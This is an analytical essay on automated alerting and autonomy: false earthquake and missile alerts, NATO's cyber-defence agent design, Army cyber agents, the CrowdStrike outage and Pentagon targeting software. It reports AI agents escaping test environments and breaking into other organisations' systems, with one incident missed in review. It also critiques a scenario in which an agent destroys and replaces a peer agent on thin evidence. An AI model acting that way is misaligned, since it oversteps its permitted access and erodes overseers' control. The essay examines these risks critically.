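USGS soon deleted the earthquake from its website and posted on X that the alerts were cancelled. The cancellation came several minutes after the alert according to Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, but roughly an hour after it according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*. The MyShake team posted a statement at 9:55, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. By then at least one television station had reported the earthquake as real.

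A ShakeAlert manager told KQED that this was the first "through and through" false alert the system had delivered. Lux and colleagues had already found one event with no corresponding earthquake, so he presumably meant the first to reach the public.

Afterwards, ShakeAlert temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. This removed a source of false alarms but presumably also slowed the detection of real earthquakes there. USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false signals and had to do so without losing speed.

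### Phones as seismometers

Most countries can't afford a network like ShakeAlert's. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts instead uses the accelerometers in phones, the sensors that detect tilt so the screen can rotate. When a phone is plugged in and still, a small program on it checks for the sudden movement typical of a P-wave or S-wave. If the program detects that movement, it sends the readings and a rough location to Google's servers.

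A passing lorry can shake a single phone, so the servers look for many phones moving in the same area and check whether the movement spreads outwards as seismic waves would. If the match is good enough, the software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and predicts the shaking. If the estimated magnitude is above 4.5, it sends alerts of two kinds. "Be Aware" alerts are for weak or light shaking and appear as ordinary notifications with a distinctive sound. "Take Action" alerts are for moderate or stronger shaking, and they fill the screen, sound a loud alarm and override Do Not Disturb.

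Google began sending alerts based on phone detections in April 2021. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, Google, 2025) estimates that 2.5 billion people have access to earthquake warnings, up from 250 million in 2019, largely because of this system. On the West Coast of the United States, Android phones deliver ShakeAlert's warnings instead of alerts based on phone detections.

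By the end of March 2024, the system had sent alerts for 1,279 events, and only three were false. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) attributes two of these to thunderstorms, whose thunder shook phones across a wide area. The third came from an unrelated mass notification that made many separate phones vibrate at once, much as one broken link caused errors at three stations in Nevada. Google's researchers have since improved their model of how sound shakes phones.

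Three of the 1,279 alerts were false, or about 0.2%. But an alert counted as true if there was any earthquake, even if the software badly misjudged its size.

### The miss in Turkey

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey, and a second large one followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died, many of them in buildings that collapsed while they slept. Google's system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released at least 20,000 times as much energy as the estimate implied.

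The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* gives the numbers of alerts. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran it on data from the first earthquake.

| | Take Action alerts | Be Aware alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, sent at the time | 469 | about 500,000 |
| First earthquake, simulated with the corrected algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |
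| Second earthquake, sent at the time | 8,158 | just under 4 million |

About one in 20,000 of the people who should have received the stronger alert got it. The others lost up to 35 seconds of warning. The weaker Be Aware alert would have woken few people at that hour because it doesn't override Do Not Disturb.

The simulation shows that the phones had recorded enough data to support a much better warning. It is weaker evidence of how well the changed algorithm would perform in the next large earthquake, because the researchers already knew the right answer when they made the changes.

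Google was slow to disclose the failure. In 2023 it told the BBC that the system had "performed well", although BBC reporters spent months in affected towns and cities without finding anyone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. The *Science* paper gave the details in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the earthquakes. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated by the delay. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some governments might decide they didn't need their own warning system because Google had one. Governments need to know about the system's worst failure to make that choice sensibly.

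### A better result that hid a similar failure

On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, reports that Android's system detected the earthquake in just over five seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. Of the people living where the shaking was at least weak, 90% were in areas that received a timely Be Aware alert, with a median warning of 56 seconds.

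The Take Action alert did far worse. About eight million people were in the area with moderate or stronger shaking, and 99% of them were outside the area the software warned. The other 1% would have received the alert 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking reached them. The final magnitude estimate of 6.04 was only slightly too low, but that error made the predicted area of moderate shaking far too small.

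The earthquake happened at lunchtime, when a Be Aware notification was useful. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would have failed to wake most people at night, and that judging the system by its Be Aware alerts hides "critical performance gaps". Two years after the disaster, the alert designed to wake people still missed almost everyone who needed it. The 90% figure barely reflects this failure because it includes millions of people in distant places who were in no danger.

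### Hawaii's alert, sent by a person

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false alert telling them that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter. A human in the loop, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, sent the alert.

The agency was holding a drill during a shift change. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) gave a Senate committee the findings of Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigators. The recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" three times, but it also included the text of a real alert, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". As in NORAD's alert of November 1979, realistic test material was mistaken for a real warning. The day supervisor misunderstood who was running the drill and was not in the room. Only one employee believed the missile was real, and he sent the alert. McGinnis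 therefore concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped him.

After that, no one else could stop the alert. Phone companies and most broadcasters relayed it automatically within seconds, and the system does not let them question a message.

Correcting the alert took much longer. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels as the alert. The agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, the state's investigation found that the employee "just sat there and didn't respond" when told to cancel the alert, so a colleague had to take over his computer.

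Civil Beat (2018) reports that the agency had run 26 earlier drills of this alert. Afterwards it prepared a template for corrections and required more supervision of drills and alerts. The FCC's investigators recommended that agencies everywhere require a second person to check any alert that affects a large part of the population. They also recommended that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the original alert.

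A missile's half-hour flight leaves time for a colleague to read and approve the alert, which takes only seconds, so the Hawaii case is poor evidence that software should send missile alerts alone. In most earthquakes, the same check would use up the warning time. The Nevada case is therefore a poor reason to require human approval of earthquake alerts.

### When a false alarm is acceptable

Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *B* the harm that the advised action prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that the action does if it isn't. Sending the alert does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

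***p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)**

If taking cover prevents 99 times as much harm in a real earthquake as it causes in a false alarm, an alert is worth sending at any probability above 1%. If an evacuation prevents only four times as much harm as it causes, the probability has to exceed 20%. The USGS threshold follows the same logic. Lux and colleagues explain that USGS set it below the magnitude at which damage is likely, to allow for earthquakes that the software underestimates.

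How easily an action can be undone matters separately from how much disruption it causes. Someone who has crouched under a desk can stand up again, and a train that has slowed can speed up. People also have little need of a correction after a false earthquake warning, because if the ground is still after a minute or two, they can tell that the danger has passed or never existed. In October 2026, Japan's system mistakenly forecast a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, and AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) reports that the warning was withdrawn after eight minutes. By then, most of the people it had frightened would have realized that something was wrong. In Hawaii, people could not take silence as a sign of safety, because a missile might still have been on its way. They needed the correction far more and waited much longer for it.

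Responding to a tsunami warning is more disruptive than responding to an earthquake warning. When officials in Washington State mistakenly set off coastal sirens in late 2026, people fled and made large numbers of calls to emergency lines, according to Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026). Some of those calls could have delayed help for other emergencies.

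Earthquake warnings do little harm only if people follow the advice. McGuire and colleagues note that people often get hurt trying to move during strong shaking. In the Marmara earthquake, at least 359 people were injured in Istanbul, mostly because of panic, though nobody has shown how much the alerts increased or reduced it. After two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, videos showed phones sounding 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking and people rushing outside. Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), an interview with Mousavi, presents this as a success. It may well have been, since people had that much time and the buildings were weak. With five seconds of warning, people who rushed outside could be on the stairs when the shaking started.

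### What repeated false alarms do to the public

The formula leaves out the effect of a false alarm on later alerts. If people become less likely to respond to a real one, *C* should include that loss, which could be much larger than the inconvenience of taking cover.

Google's surveys suggest that people are quite forgiving of alerts that arrive late or warn of shaking they don't feel. In the *Science* study, 84% of users who responded said they would trust the system more next time, although only 36% had received the alert before they felt shaking. Stogaitis reports that 79% of those who felt no shaking still found the alert very helpful. But in the Marmara survey, which had about 67,000 responses, people who had felt no shaking were more likely than others to say they would trust the alerts less. Late alerts did more damage to trust, as most of the people who lost trust had received theirs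 after the shaking.

These surveys probably overstate the public's tolerance. People chose whether to answer, and anyone who had already switched the alerts off never saw the questions. The surveys also record what people say after one alert, which may differ from what they do after several. McGuire and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers did not yet understand how alert fatigue affects earthquake warnings.

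Most alerts that feel false are about real earthquakes. On 24 June 2026, more than a million people in Northern California received an alert for an earthquake in Mendocino County. The alert gave a magnitude of 6.0, and the preliminary measurement was 5.6. The earthquake caused damage near the epicentre, but people in San Francisco felt little. Barmann (2026), in *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*, sounded weary of the alerts. The system had worked by USGS's standards, because the apps send warnings wherever even weak shaking is expected.

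McGuire and colleagues calculate that ShakeAlert's partners could raise the minimum magnitude for alerts to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes. That would remove many alerts for small earthquakes, but not the Mendocino alert, because the estimated magnitude was above 5.5. Raising the minimum intensity would have prevented that alert from reaching most of the Bay Area. But more people would die in some large earthquakes, because the predicted area of moderate shaking grows as the rupture grows, and people who aren't alerted until that area reaches them get much less warning.

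## Cyber-defence agents on military networks

An agent that defends a computer network can respond to a threat itself, because the threat and the remedy are both software. It can block a connection, delete a file or cut a machine off from the network, whereas a phone that sounds an earthquake alert leaves its owner to take cover. Apart from air-defence weapons such as Patriot, network defence is probably where armed forces are closest to letting agents act routinely on their own alerts.

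One reason to use cyber-defence agents is that malicious software, or malware, can spread between computers in seconds, far faster than an analyst can check the logs. Another is that an armoured vehicle or small outpost, unlike a headquarters, usually has no security specialists, and enemy jamming or a need for radio silence can cut it off from people who could help.

### NATO's design for an agent in a vehicle

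In 2016, NATO set up a research group called IST-152 to work out what a cyber-defence agent on a military vehicle would need. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents the group's design. The group assumes that malware has probably already entered a computer on a vehicle, ship or drone, that the crew have neither the skill nor the time to remove it, and that communications are intermittent at best. The agent must find the malware and destroy or weaken it. It must also stay hidden, because the malware may try to destroy it first. No agent with these abilities existed when the group published its design.

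The agent first collects network traffic, system logs, file changes and data about its own condition. It then compares these data with stored patterns of normal and hostile behaviour to identify the "world state". In one of the group's examples, maintenance equipment infects a vehicle's control computer, and the malware spreads to the battle-management system and then to the radios. The agent does not detect the initial infection. It later detects an unusual connection between the control computer and the battle-management system and marks both as suspect. It also detects the attempt to reach the radios but not the malware taking them over, so it has to act on incomplete information.

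The agent next plans its response. Suppose the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed unexpectedly and the agent detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. The planner lists the feasible actions, which might be to do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. For each action, it predicts the states that could follow, such as a weapon malfunction after the radio is shut down. It then repeats the process from each predicted state, which produces a tree of possible futures. With three actions at each step and three possible outcomes for each action, there are 9 branches after one step and 59,049 after five, so the agent has to ignore most of the tree.

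Another component chooses among the plans according to their likely effectiveness, speed and risk. It also considers the mission's goals, which may conflict, such as keeping the crew safe and achieving a tactical objective. In an emergency, it takes one of the first plans it receives without waiting for better ones. This saves time, but it means the agent deliberates least in combat, when a mistaken shutdown could kill the crew.

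The agent acts with an administrator's powers over the computer. It checks whether each step worked and had the expected effect, and revises its plan if not. It can also negotiate with other agents, a command centre or a human operator to share information and agree on a joint response. The group left open whether a master agent should direct the others. A master would make coordination simpler, but if the enemy disabled it, the whole defence might fail.

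Finally, the agent can learn from the results. Kott and colleagues describe three options for a mission: the agent doesn't learn, it records information without changing its behaviour, or it revises its own goals and policies as it goes. The last option could help against unfamiliar malware, but the agent might then follow policies that nobody has tested.

### Twenty-eight seconds without help

In an appendix to the NATO design, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott imagine an agent called Blue-17 defending a device such as a soldier's phone. The timings in their scenario are only illustrative.

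| Seconds | What Blue-17 does |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Asks the command centre for instructions |
| 3 | Has no reply, so asks two neighbouring agents |
| 10 | Stops waiting |
| 12 | Blocks the malware or diverts it into a decoy system |
| 23 | Receives a reply from its neighbour Blue-23 with an invalid digital signature |
| 28 | Decides that Blue-23 is compromised and quarantines or destroys it |
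| 28.3 | Replaces Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

Blue-17 sends a request for help because its confidence that it has found malware is low. When nobody answers, it diverts the suspected malware into a decoy. This is a sensible compromise, since it limits the damage while the agent gathers more evidence.

Its treatment of Blue-23 is harder to defend. Blue-17 destroys software on another device and replaces it on the evidence of one message. A compromised agent might send an invalid signature, but so might a healthy one whose message was damaged by jamming. An enemy could also forge a bad message to make the agents attack each other. Blue-17's response also conflicts with the rest of the design, in which an agent may take destructive action only on its own computer and may copy itself to another only in exceptional circumstances.

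De Lucia and colleagues suggest that an agent with low or moderate confidence could refer the decision to a human analyst. But in this scenario the analyst is out of reach, so referring the decision would mean doing nothing. They also worry that Blue-17 might learn that asking headquarters is useless and stop doing it. A learning program could easily learn this from these 28 seconds.

### Risks the designers named

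Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could "break" the computer it is defending, disable important software or destroy data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. This principle is reasonable, but applying it requires estimates of both harms, and the design includes no figures for either. A false alarm could also lead the agent to block a message the mission depends on.

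The enemy may also turn the agents against their owners. A captured agent could send false information to neighbouring agents or train them to ignore an attack. The group recommends hardware that checks the agent's software when the computer starts, but this doesn't detect later attacks. An agent that can copy itself might also spread beyond its intended network, as the Morris worm did across the early internet in 1988. Proposed safeguards include requiring several machines to approve each copy and making an agent delete itself if it leaves the network.

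The group expected development to take eight or nine years. One unsolved research problem it listed was how to establish that an agent is fit for service.

### Task Force Lexington

In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries, created Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents. By August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

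Each agent does a job that a person would normally do. Some do data engineering, some examine individual computers for signs of intrusion, and others simulate attacks to test the Army's defences. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that by October the task force had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. Cyber Protection Teams defend networks and hunt for intruders.

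The agents first practise in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep their mistakes from harming real systems. People watch them, correct their errors and retrain them before letting them work in the Army's part of the live network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says the agents train to the same standard as people. That standard is a useful minimum, but passing a human test is weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a person, because software can fail in ways that a test written for people doesn't cover. Copies of one agent may also all make the same mistake, while people on a team would probably make different ones.

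According to Lawrence, Eubank said at the Association of the United States Army's conference in October that the command bases its guardrails on what people have learned about running networks, and then asks how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said that, for now, all the work has a human in the loop.

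It is unclear how closely people supervise individual actions. In August, Eubank said that humans were "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Ceder adds that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily check may be enough for an agent that only looks for intruders and writes reports, but it would come too late to stop an agent from disconnecting a machine. For the command's description to hold, a person would need to approve each disconnection.

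Approval will become harder as the agents do more. Eubank said that an agent took two days to finish work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. If checking such work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a person would need more than two weeks to check two days of the agent's output. The command would then have to hire more checkers, check only samples or trust the agent. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agent's work was as good as the officer's.

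The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports that a monitoring prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity. Because intrusions are rare, most of the alerts from a system with that detection rate could still be false. An agent that acts on its alerts needs most of them to be true.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to connect alerts directly to defensive actions. In August 2026, the Army asked companies for software called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that IRON would take data from the Army's network sensors and send commands to existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender. Its seven functions range from temporarily blocking traffic to patching vulnerable software.

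These tools serve as "policy enforcement points", which control access to a network or its data. The National Security Agency's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* gives the example of software that detects unusual behaviour by a user and signals an enforcement point to disconnect the user, without needing a person's approval.

More than 100 companies responded to the Army's request. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has said the agents would respond with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". AFCEA reports that he also wants to extend Panoptic Junction, a tool that identifies threats, so that it can act on them.

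The Army asked that IRON distinguish threats from false positives and record every action it takes. Administrators must be able to set the confidence thresholds for different responses, stop pending high-level actions within seconds and undo the agents' commands. These safeguards are needed because the agents will make mistakes, but each has limits. Administrators cannot stop an action that has already happened. Undoing a command can restore a connection, but it cannot recover a message that failed to arrive while the connection was down. If the agent has cut the link that carries the undo command, someone may have to visit the machine.

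### The commanders' case and the laboratories' incidents

Army officials argue that people alone can't keep up with the volume of sensor data or with attackers who use AI. Earlier in 2026, the Army asked 15 technology companies to help it plan for thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that Eubank said in April that AI developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had "arrived today". If attackers can strike thousands of machines at once, requiring a person to approve every response will leave many of those machines undefended.

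Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, says that the number of previously unknown flaws available to attackers has risen tenfold. AI can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Both trends are good reasons to automate detection and much of the routine repair work. They are weaker evidence for letting agents respond without approval. The case for that depends on how much damage an attacker does while a person is deciding, which a count of flaws doesn't measure.

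Stanton won't accept an agent whose operators don't understand what it does. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports his example of an infantryman under fire who depends on a software-defined radio. An agent might change a network setting and cut off that radio. Stanton calls this "an unacceptable risk" and suggests testing changes first on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. The simulation would reveal the danger only if it included the infantryman's dependence on the connection.

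These concerns grew in 2026, when several leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, called one incident a "reality check" because nobody had intended it, whereas an enemy would be trying to cause harm. He also warned that vulnerable agents would give attackers another way into the network.

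Eubank said in October that none of his command's agents "have strayed". That record is encouraging, but it covers only a few months of narrow roles and close supervision, so it can't be used to predict how the agents would behave with fewer guardrails. The record is also accurate only if the command notices when an agent strays, and one of the AI companies missed an incident in its first review. The companies' agents escaped from test environments, so the command has reason to examine its own sandbox carefully.

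The same command wants agents that can attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents on a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through networks and "neutralize" targets. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems had already attacked unintended targets. His objection is most serious for offensive agents, which need permission to enter other people's systems. A defensive agent can work with permissions limited to the Army's own network, although the companies' incidents show that such a limit may not hold.

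Agents can also help defenders without taking action on the network. *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow* (Weingartner, 2026) describes Aegis-4, a prototype that Air Force Major Gabrielle Nesburg developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Its four agents help people decide what they need to know about a threat, which data would reveal it and whether their sensors are in the right places. A mistake could leave a gap in monitoring, but it wouldn't directly disconnect anyone.

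### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor disabled computers it was protecting, without any attack or false alarm. The sensor runs continuously on customers' machines and looks for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can observe almost everything and start before most malware can. However, an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

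CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the failure happened. The company regularly sent sensors new detection rules over the internet as data files, so it could respond to new kinds of attack without replacing the sensor's program. In February 2024, it added a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange information. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20.

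The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for that input. When sensors tried to read the missing input, they read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

Several checks could have prevented this:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
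| Count the inputs when building the sensor | CrowdStrike had no such check |
| Test each input with a specific value | The tests accepted any value for the 21st input |
| Validate the new rule before release | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs |
| Run the new rule in the actual sensor software | CrowdStrike relied on an earlier test of a different rule |
| Stop the sensor from reading past the end of the list | The sensor had no such check |
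| Release the rule to a few machines first | CrowdStrike did not stage the release |

CrowdStrike released the rule partly because it trusted its validator and earlier rules of this type had worked, according to its preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*. But those earlier releases had never tested the faulty part.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update disabled millions of Windows devices, and Microsoft estimated the number at about 8.5 million. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online. This common-cause failure spread so widely because many machines ran the same sensor and received the same file. A backup computer running Falcon would not have helped if it had received the update too.

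CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added the missing checks. It also began releasing new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and expanding only if those machines kept working. It gave customers more control over when and where they received updates. If a first group had contained 1% of the computers that crashed, the company could have stopped the release after about 85,000 crashed. Machines in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack, but a short delay would have been far less harmful than the outage.

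The sensor's rules were ordinary pattern matching, separate from its AI models, so the outage is weak evidence about the judgement of AI agents. It is much stronger evidence of the danger of giving one piece of software deep access to millions of machines. Staged release would also help with updates to military agents, but it wouldn't cover an agent that changes its own policies during a mission, because no test group would receive the changes first.

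### When isolation does the damage

The usual way to contain malware is to isolate the infected machine. If the alert is true, this can save the rest of the network. If it is false, the defender has disabled a healthy machine, which may be just what an attacker wanted. The harm varies greatly between defensive actions:

| Action | Harm if the alert is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a decoy password file | Almost none | Delete it |
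| Block a connection temporarily | Legitimate messages don't arrive | Lift the block |
| Isolate a computer | Its users lose its services | Reconnect it, if staff can reach it |
| Delete a suspicious file | Useful software may stop working | Restore it, if there is a backup |
| Shut down a radio in combat | The crew can't call for help | Turn it on again, though the lost time may matter |

The rule for sending earthquake alerts also applies to isolating devices. If isolating an infected office laptop prevents 19 times as much harm as isolating a healthy one causes, the agent should isolate a laptop when the probability of infection is above 5%. For a radio in combat, the harm prevented and the harm caused might be equal, so the probability would have to exceed 50%. An alert with a 30% chance of being true would justify isolating the laptop but not the radio.

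A single confidence threshold for the whole network would therefore be a mistake. IRON's adjustable thresholds could allow for the difference, but someone has to know what each machine is for, and a machine's importance can change within minutes. A radio that is idle in the morning may be a soldier's only way to call for help in the afternoon. An agent cut off from headquarters can't get updates on such changes.

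Decoys can help an agent confirm an intrusion before it acts. Kott and colleagues describe an agent that plants a fake password file and watches whether anything opens it. Legitimate software has little reason to open the file, so an attempt to do so is fairly strong evidence of an intruder. The agent can then take a more disruptive step with greater confidence. However, this method takes time and fails if the malware ignores the decoy.

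A false alarm could also affect many machines at once. If a routine software update resembled malware, agents with the same rules might isolate every computer that installed it. Administrators could limit the damage by requiring human approval before the agents isolate more than, say, ten machines. But this would also slow the response to real, fast-spreading malware, the threat against which the Army most wants autonomous agents.

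## The Pentagon's Agent Network and its planned missile-threat alerting software

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of software agents. Unlike the cyber agents the Army wants, which would act on the networks they watch, these would watch and advise but leave action to people. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the agents do not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

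The Pentagon has published little about the design, but the announcement implies that the software will have to exercise a good deal of judgement. For example, if a radio intercept and a satellite image both suggested that a mobile missile launcher had left its base, an agent would have to find the two reports among thousands, connect them, decide that the launcher matters, and offer the commander choices such as following or striking it.

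The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the military commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The two named contractors are Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents. Officials promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but they do not appear to have published any results since June or said which headquarters use the agents.

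Earlier descriptions of Agent Network were more ambitious. Tom's Hardware reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo included it as a project for "AI-driven kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and executing those steps goes further than advising on them. By June, MeriTalk was describing "human-supervised" agents for planning, predictive targeting and decisions. The Pentagon may have narrowed the project or only changed how it describes it.

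### Maven, the system underneath

Agent Network builds on the Palantir technology behind the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that every US regional command now uses. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most detailed public account of Maven. The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

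Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, and Maven uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

Language models, which came later, answer analysts' questions, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. In Palantir's demonstrations, an analyst starts the process by asking a question. Agent Network's agents would search without being asked, so they would keep a continuous watch.

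Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until 2026. After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS could not establish which model would replace Claude. Two models may rank the same reports differently, so a good test result for Agent Network with one model would be weak evidence about its performance with another.

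### A request for missile-threat alerts

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for software that would do much of the work NORAD officers did in 1979. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* explains that information about space and missile threats is scattered across many sources, and that existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects flying close together. The engine would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture.

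DIU wants each result within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The software would normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but must handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Such a burst seems most likely during an attack, yet DIU lists proven two-second performance under a full burst as an optional strength of a proposal. A demonstrated ability to validate the models on realistic test cases is also optional, although every company must supply documents that let the government evaluate its models and data.

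The request specifies how fast the software must be but sets no maximum rate for false alarms or missed threats.

The difference between two seconds and five is small compared with an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. It matters more against short-range missiles and large mixed attacks. Peck (2026) points out in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that interceptors are expensive and scarce, so operators have to decide quickly where to use them. Faster fusion could also give people more time to check a warning, as long as the next step still doesn't start until they have checked it.

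Each alert would come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and a record of where the data came from. These requirements are useful because, in June 1980 for example, an officer who could see that a warning rested entirely on one NORAD message would have had good reason to doubt it. But DIU also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded. An accurate score will often be low when the data are poor, and a company that took the request literally might tune its software to give scores that are too high.

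### One alert, three kinds of response

DIU wants the same alerts to support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow. People would see the alerts on a display, and other programs would receive them through a direct link.

| Workflow | What happens after an alert | What can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in the loop | An analyst examines the evidence before anyone acts | The analyst's refusal |
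| Human on the loop | Software begins a response while an operator watches | A veto, if it comes in time |
| Automated | Another program receives the alert and responds | Rules that someone wrote beforehand |

DIU does not specify what the automated workflow would do. It might only turn a radar towards the object, which would do little harm and could provide independent confirmation, or it might do much more. In a separate request for software to link the Space Force's command systems, DIU wrote that it wanted to "close the kill chains" across the service.

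The same score can justify one of these responses and rule out another. Under the formula for earthquake warnings, turning a spare radar might be worthwhile at a probability of 5%, moving a satellite out of the way at 50%, and firing an interceptor over a crowded airport only at 95%. An alert scored at 60% would justify the first two. If such alerts are true only 20% of the time, moving the satellite is a mistake, though turning the radar is still sensible. An analyst may notice over several months that the scores are too high, but a program that receives only the number will keep using it. Automated responses therefore depend heavily on reliable scores, which language models may not provide.

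A good record while analysts review its alerts can also make the software look safer than it is. Suppose the engine issues 100 alerts, 90 true and ten false, and the analysts approve all the true ones and reject eight of the false ones. The command responds wrongly only twice. If the same alerts fed an automated workflow, the command would respond wrongly ten times, even though the detector had not changed. Patriot crews could similarly switch between semi-automatic and automatic fire, and evidence gathered in one mode was of limited use for judging the other.

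Faster alerting also makes a brief fault more dangerous. NORAD's false missile count of 28 May 1980 disappeared after six seconds, before anyone acted on it. Software that passed the count to another program within two seconds would have given that program four seconds to act before the count disappeared. A cancellation would then have had to reach every program and person that had received the alert.

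Sending one alert to everybody can also make a threat seem better confirmed than it is. If an automated workflow raises an air-defence unit's readiness, an analyst may see the unit preparing and assume that somebody else has confirmed the threat, when the analyst and the unit are relying on the same alert. The record of sources that DIU requires could prevent this mistake, but only if it also includes the actions an alert triggers.

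### The figures on time saved

Officials already have figures for what Maven can do. The first two comparisons below come from CSIS, the third from Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to Congress as the Pentagon's AI chief, and the fourth from Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

| Measure | Before Maven | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
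| Targets struck in 24 hours | About 100 | More than 1,000, in Iran |
| Staff in a targeting cell | More than 2,000, in the Iraq war | About 20, in exercises |
| Time to coordinate targeting at Central Command | Weeks | Hours |
| Wait for new satellite images | Hours | Minutes, with possible targets marked |

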